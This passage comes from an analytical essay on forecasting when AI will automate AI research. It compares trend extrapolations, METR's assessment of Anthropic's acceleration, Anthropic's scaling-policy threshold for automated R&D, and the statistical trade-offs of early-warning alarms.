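A simplified calculation assumes that effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year and that 37.5% of tasks, the middle of Kwa's range, were automated in January 2026. AI then reaches 99% automation around the end of 2028 with the fast value of v and in 2034 with the slow one, although the slope of the capability trend is the same in both cases. In the full model, automation speeds up research while the growth of compute and staff slows after 2029, and the median for 99% automation is 2032.

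Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict that superhuman AI researchers will arrive before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. But the model cannot be tested on past data as the price models were, because it mainly describes AI's effect on AI research, and AI did little of that research before 2025.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simple version of this method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings. The following table changes one input at a time, using other values mentioned in the August update.

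| Input changed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Current uplift of 4, from a survey of Anthropic staff | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | April 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 at the automated coder | September 2028 |

The largest change in the forecasts comes from the value used for current uplift. The low value comes from an experiment by METR, and the high one from people estimating their own speed-up. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the experimental method as now unreliable, because some developers declined to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up.

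The AI Futures Project also extrapolated the revenue of leading AI companies, which had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. Extrapolating uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates for the automated coder, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. It is a weak reason, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, and they acknowledge in a footnote that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

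### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project also compares actual events with the scenario in *AI 2027*. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%, and the August update put it at 70% to 90%. In November the project estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

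In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody substantially slows development down. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's investigation of Anthropic, in which METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current, roughly twofold acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times.

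| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of R&D tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |

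These dates are close together, but the methods share much of their evidence, and most of it comes from one company. If the acceleration at Anthropic was a single jump rather than a lasting change in slope, several of the dates are too early.

Another problem with the last row is that three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Either something unlikely happened, or the model was wrong, or the estimate of 1.7 is too high. Keeping only the runs that match 1.7 assumes that this estimate is right and relies on the part of the model that its makers had considered least likely. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. If AI caused 80% of that, AI's contribution could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.6 times. When Lifland and colleagues also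 required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later. They describe their search for what went wrong with the model as highly preliminary.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra argues that doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires a far larger boost to researchers' labour. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so if labour and compute matter equally, the boost to labour has to be the square of this speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because good ideas become harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelve times. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

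This result depends heavily on the equal weighting. METR's simpler model gives labour an exponent of at most 0.35 instead of 0.5. With an exponent of 0.35, labour would need a boost of about 14 times for algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, compared with six under Cotra's assumption. With an exponent of 0.2, it would need a boost of nearly 100 times. The reported boost of twelve therefore fits METR's finding well under some assumptions and is far too small under others, and the trend in capability scores does not determine which exponent is right.

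## Arguments and policies that rest on a trend

People use AI trends to forecast dates, and to argue that a crash or a plateau is coming or that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Anthropic has also written a change in a trend's slope into its safety policy. The table lists four common arguments, each with two premises. An asterisk marks the premise that statistical tests are relevant to.

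| What has happened | What connects it to the conclusion | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons have doubled every few months for years | They will keep doubling at that rate* | AI will reach a given horizon by a given date |
| Every earlier AI boom ended in a winter* | The same causes are at work now | This boom will end in a winter |
| Every exponential so far has turned into an S-curve | AI's growth is already close to its turning point* | A plateau is near |
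| AI capabilities are improving faster than before* | AI's own work is the best explanation | AI is already speeding up AI research |

### Lines, winters and plateaus

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* projects that, if recent trends hold, AI agents may match human researchers at difficult, months-long projects in under a decade. This can be persuasive even to someone who doesn't treat the trend as a law of nature, because growth has continued through large changes in how companies train models. Anyone who expects a change should therefore name its cause. But "recent trends" is ambiguous, because METR's doubling time depends heavily on the starting year. A forecaster who assumes that the rate will hold still has to choose which rate to use.

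In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks an AI could train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two. Clark expects this to happen first with smaller models, because frontier models cost far more and depend on many people's work. A trend line could not show this difference between smaller and frontier models.

Chauvet's 30-year cycle, which placed stagnation after the criticism of 2018, is the boldest version of the argument from past winters. A better version drops the dates and relies on the pattern of hype and withdrawal that expert systems followed. Even so, "every boom" means two booms. Suppose we begin by treating every rate at which booms end in winters, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. After s winters in n booms, the chance that the next boom ends in a winter is (s + 1)/(n + 2). That chance is 50% before we count any booms,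 and two winters in two booms raise it to 75%. If Haigh is right that the first winter did not happen, we have one winter in two booms, and the chance returns to 50%.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani based their argument for a plateau on the sigmoid that AI models have since exceeded. The argument is stronger if it starts from the inputs. The largest training runs can't keep growing faster than the supply of chips for many more years, whichever curve fits best. However, slower growth in compute would not by itself mean a plateau in capability, because algorithms could still improve. A sigmoid looks exponential until it is fairly close to its ceiling, so the fact that every exponential ends is no reason to think this one will end soon.

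### Doubt widens the range in both directions

Doubts about a trend, by themselves, make both early and late dates for AI more likely, though people often treat them only as a reason to expect AI later. Suppose a forecaster expects a milestone in 36 months, with a standard deviation of 6 months. On a bell curve, the chance that it arrives within 24 months is about 2%. If a critic persuades the forecaster that the trend is much less reliable and that the standard deviation should be 12 months, that chance rises to about 16%, and so does the chance that the milestone takes more than 48 months.

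The range of forecast dates often stretches further on the late side, because a growth rate close to zero pushes the date back almost without limit. But the early side still doesn't shrink. To make late dates more likely at the expense of early ones, a critic needs evidence that growth will slow or that the estimated starting level is too high.

For many decisions, the early end of the forecast range matters most. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, records that experts disagree about how likely a dramatic acceleration is. It still recommends preparing now because the resulting systems could pose extreme risks. This is reasonable for cheap preparations but harder to defend for expensive ones, since the case for those depends on how likely the acceleration is.

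### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The argument that AI is already speeding up AI research rests on better evidence than a public chart. Cotra bases it on METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

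The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores link these benchmarks to Epoch AI's public data, so the two indices are not directly comparable.

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks (tasks in which a model acts over many steps), while mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch AI's index. Todd would watch Anthropic's index more closely because coding skills matter more for AI research, but this emphasis also makes the index a worse measure of general progress. METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks.

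The AECI estimate also depends on which models are included. According to Mowshowitz, including unreleased internal models raised it to 1.9 times, from 1.7 in an earlier system card (the safety document that comes with a model). Adding other companies' models lowers it to 1.4, and METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration could be an artifact, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

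Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to take its judgement partly on trust. In its favour, METR took no payment and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. It also conceded that it could lose future access by criticising redactions.

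### Other causes of a steeper slope

Even a real acceleration can have causes other than AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but companies also need compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has good reason to buy more of this compute, so that they can test more ideas. Tadepalli uses the formula

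software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

where labour includes work done by AI. Doubling both inputs doubles progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by 46%. If the two grow in step, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and 55% of 80% is 44%. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below half.

Whether this refutes METR depends on the question. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers faster, the acceleration would not have happened without AI, so AI deserves the larger share. Tadepalli's smaller share is the relevant one for a government that wants to know what a limit on experiment compute would achieve. Tadepalli favours such limits.

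METR lists an unusually slow historical baseline among the reasons its estimate might be too high, and thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Popst, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, suggests that companies are scaling up new, expensive training methods from a very low level, which would produce a fast but temporary rise. Popst also says that the ECI's earlier acceleration, in 2024, came at least 18 months before coding models were good enough to help researchers much. If so, AI doing research had little to do with that acceleration, which nearly doubled the slope.

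AI can speed up research without being able to do it alone. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. METR (2026) also tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. The evidence that Anthropic's progress sped up is fairly good, but the claim that AI caused most of the speedup relies much more on evidence that outsiders cannot see.

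### A slope in a safety policy

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has a threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic can meet it either by having a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by "observ[ing] or expect[ing]" a doubling of the pace of progress, meaning "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years" at the baseline rate.

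The policy attaches conditions to the doubling, and they deal with several of the problems that arise with slopes:

- Anthropic compares the new pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. An unusually slow year therefore can't serve as the baseline.
- Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so extra staff or compute alone would not be enough.
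- The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues. A single jump followed by the old pace would fail this condition.

The fixed baseline matters because if a company compared each year only with the one before, its progress could speed up by 40% a year and become nearly four times as fast in four years without ever meeting a twofold threshold. The company also controls the wording. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 after readers asked it to, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists another update to the threshold.

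Anthropic's statements since then show how hard it is to judge cases near the threshold. The public version of the August report put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under two and called a factor above two plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

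Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes the model's ability to accelerate research as "in line with current trends". This is weak reassurance if the trend is steepening, because a model can match a trend that is twice as steep as it used to be. On 9 November, Anthropic judged in the card for Mythos 5.2 that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic declared in an amended prospectus that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's direction.

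No available data could distinguish a factor of 1.97 from one of 2.03. If we treat METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on its estimate of 1.9, there is about a 37% chance that the true factor is above two. A policy triggered only by an estimate above two would still do nothing. Letting expectations count solves this problem but creates another, because the forecasts behind Anthropic's decision are not public. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't name the future models, or state how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them or when.

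### False alarms and late alarms

Suppose a company finishes a new model every two months and tracks its progress with an index. Each model scores an average of 2.5 points above the last, or 15 points a year. The gains are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Then AI doubles the average gain to 5 points. The company doesn't observe the change in the average directly, so it counts any gain above 3.75 points as large and raises the alarm after k large gains in a row.

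Before the change, 31% of gains are large by chance. Afterwards 69% are. If p is the share of large gains, the average number of models until an alarm is

(1 − pᵏ)/((1 − p)pᵏ)

| Large gains required in a row | Average time to a false alarm if nothing changes | Average time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 3 months |
| 2 | 2.3 years | 7 months |
| 3 | 8 years | 13 months |
| 4 | 26 years | 22 months |

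A company that reacts to every large gain gets about two false alarms a year. If it waits for three large gains in a row, false alarms become rare, but it typically takes 13 months to notice a real doubling in the rate of progress. By then it has made as much progress as it would have made in 26 months at the old rate. The delay is even worse if the acceleration causes further acceleration.

Measuring the gains more precisely helps more than using a cleverer rule. If the scatter in the gains were half as large, a rule requiring two large gains would produce only one false alarm every 7.7 years and detect a doubling in about five months.

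Anthropic's actual delay may have been similar to the delay for three large gains. METR dates the start of the faster growth to October 2025, and Anthropic declared the threshold met 13 months later. The comparison is loose because AI may not have caused the start of the speed-up. Still, Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus on 2 November that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only afterwards.

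A company can notice progress earlier by tracking its research, because scores rise only after the work that produces them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators of this kind. One candidate is the amount of code each engineer adds to the company's software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that this amount was constant from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 and rose more steeply in 2026.

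Leading indicators provide data sooner, but they can be hard to interpret. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) inferred that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed.

The number of false alarms a company should accept depends on what the alarm sets off. Zinner writes that Anthropic's planned measures include recording critical AI development activity, looking for dangerous behaviour by both people and AI systems, and systematically assessing its models' alignment. A company might want most of these precautions anyway, so a false alarm would do fairly little harm, which favours a sensitive trigger. Anthropic's policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which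 the company says it cannot commit to following alone. If an alarm stopped all training, two false alarms a year would be intolerable, and the company would have a strong incentive to choose a slower rule.

### Mechanisms and their mistakes

A forecaster can also start from the causes of progress instead of a curve. In 2018, budgets showed how much money was left to spend, which OpenAI's compute trend did not. A forecaster who has a mechanism can also ask what would happen if one input changed, and can check each part separately. METR (2026) describes a paper in which two of its researchers and seven other economists worked through simple models of AI accelerating AI research to learn whether to expect faster growth in capabilities. A forecaster can't answer that question by extending a straight line, because doing so assumes a constant rate.

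However, people misjudge mechanisms too. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that a fourfold speed-up of researchers' labour would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, thought a speed-up of this size was very unlikely to have happened already. Greenblatt expected AI progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, whereas METR estimated that it was about twice as fast at Anthropic. Redwood Research had also expected overall progress to be slightly slower in 2026 than in 2025, but reversed that forecast when it came to expect a large increase in training compute.

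A small disagreement about a mechanism can have large consequences. If progress rises as a power of labour, doubling its pace takes a speed-up of about 5.6 times on Greenblatt's figures and about ten times on Cotra's reasoning. Greenblatt's forecasts were also very sensitive to one input. Accepting the fourfold speed-up would have cut the median wait for an automated coder from four years to about 1.3 years.

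Comparing a forecast based on a mechanism with a trend doesn't always expose a mistake, because both can be wrong in the same direction. Greenblatt's expectation was too low, and so was the forecast for 2026 based on the growth rate of time horizons from 2019 to 2025.
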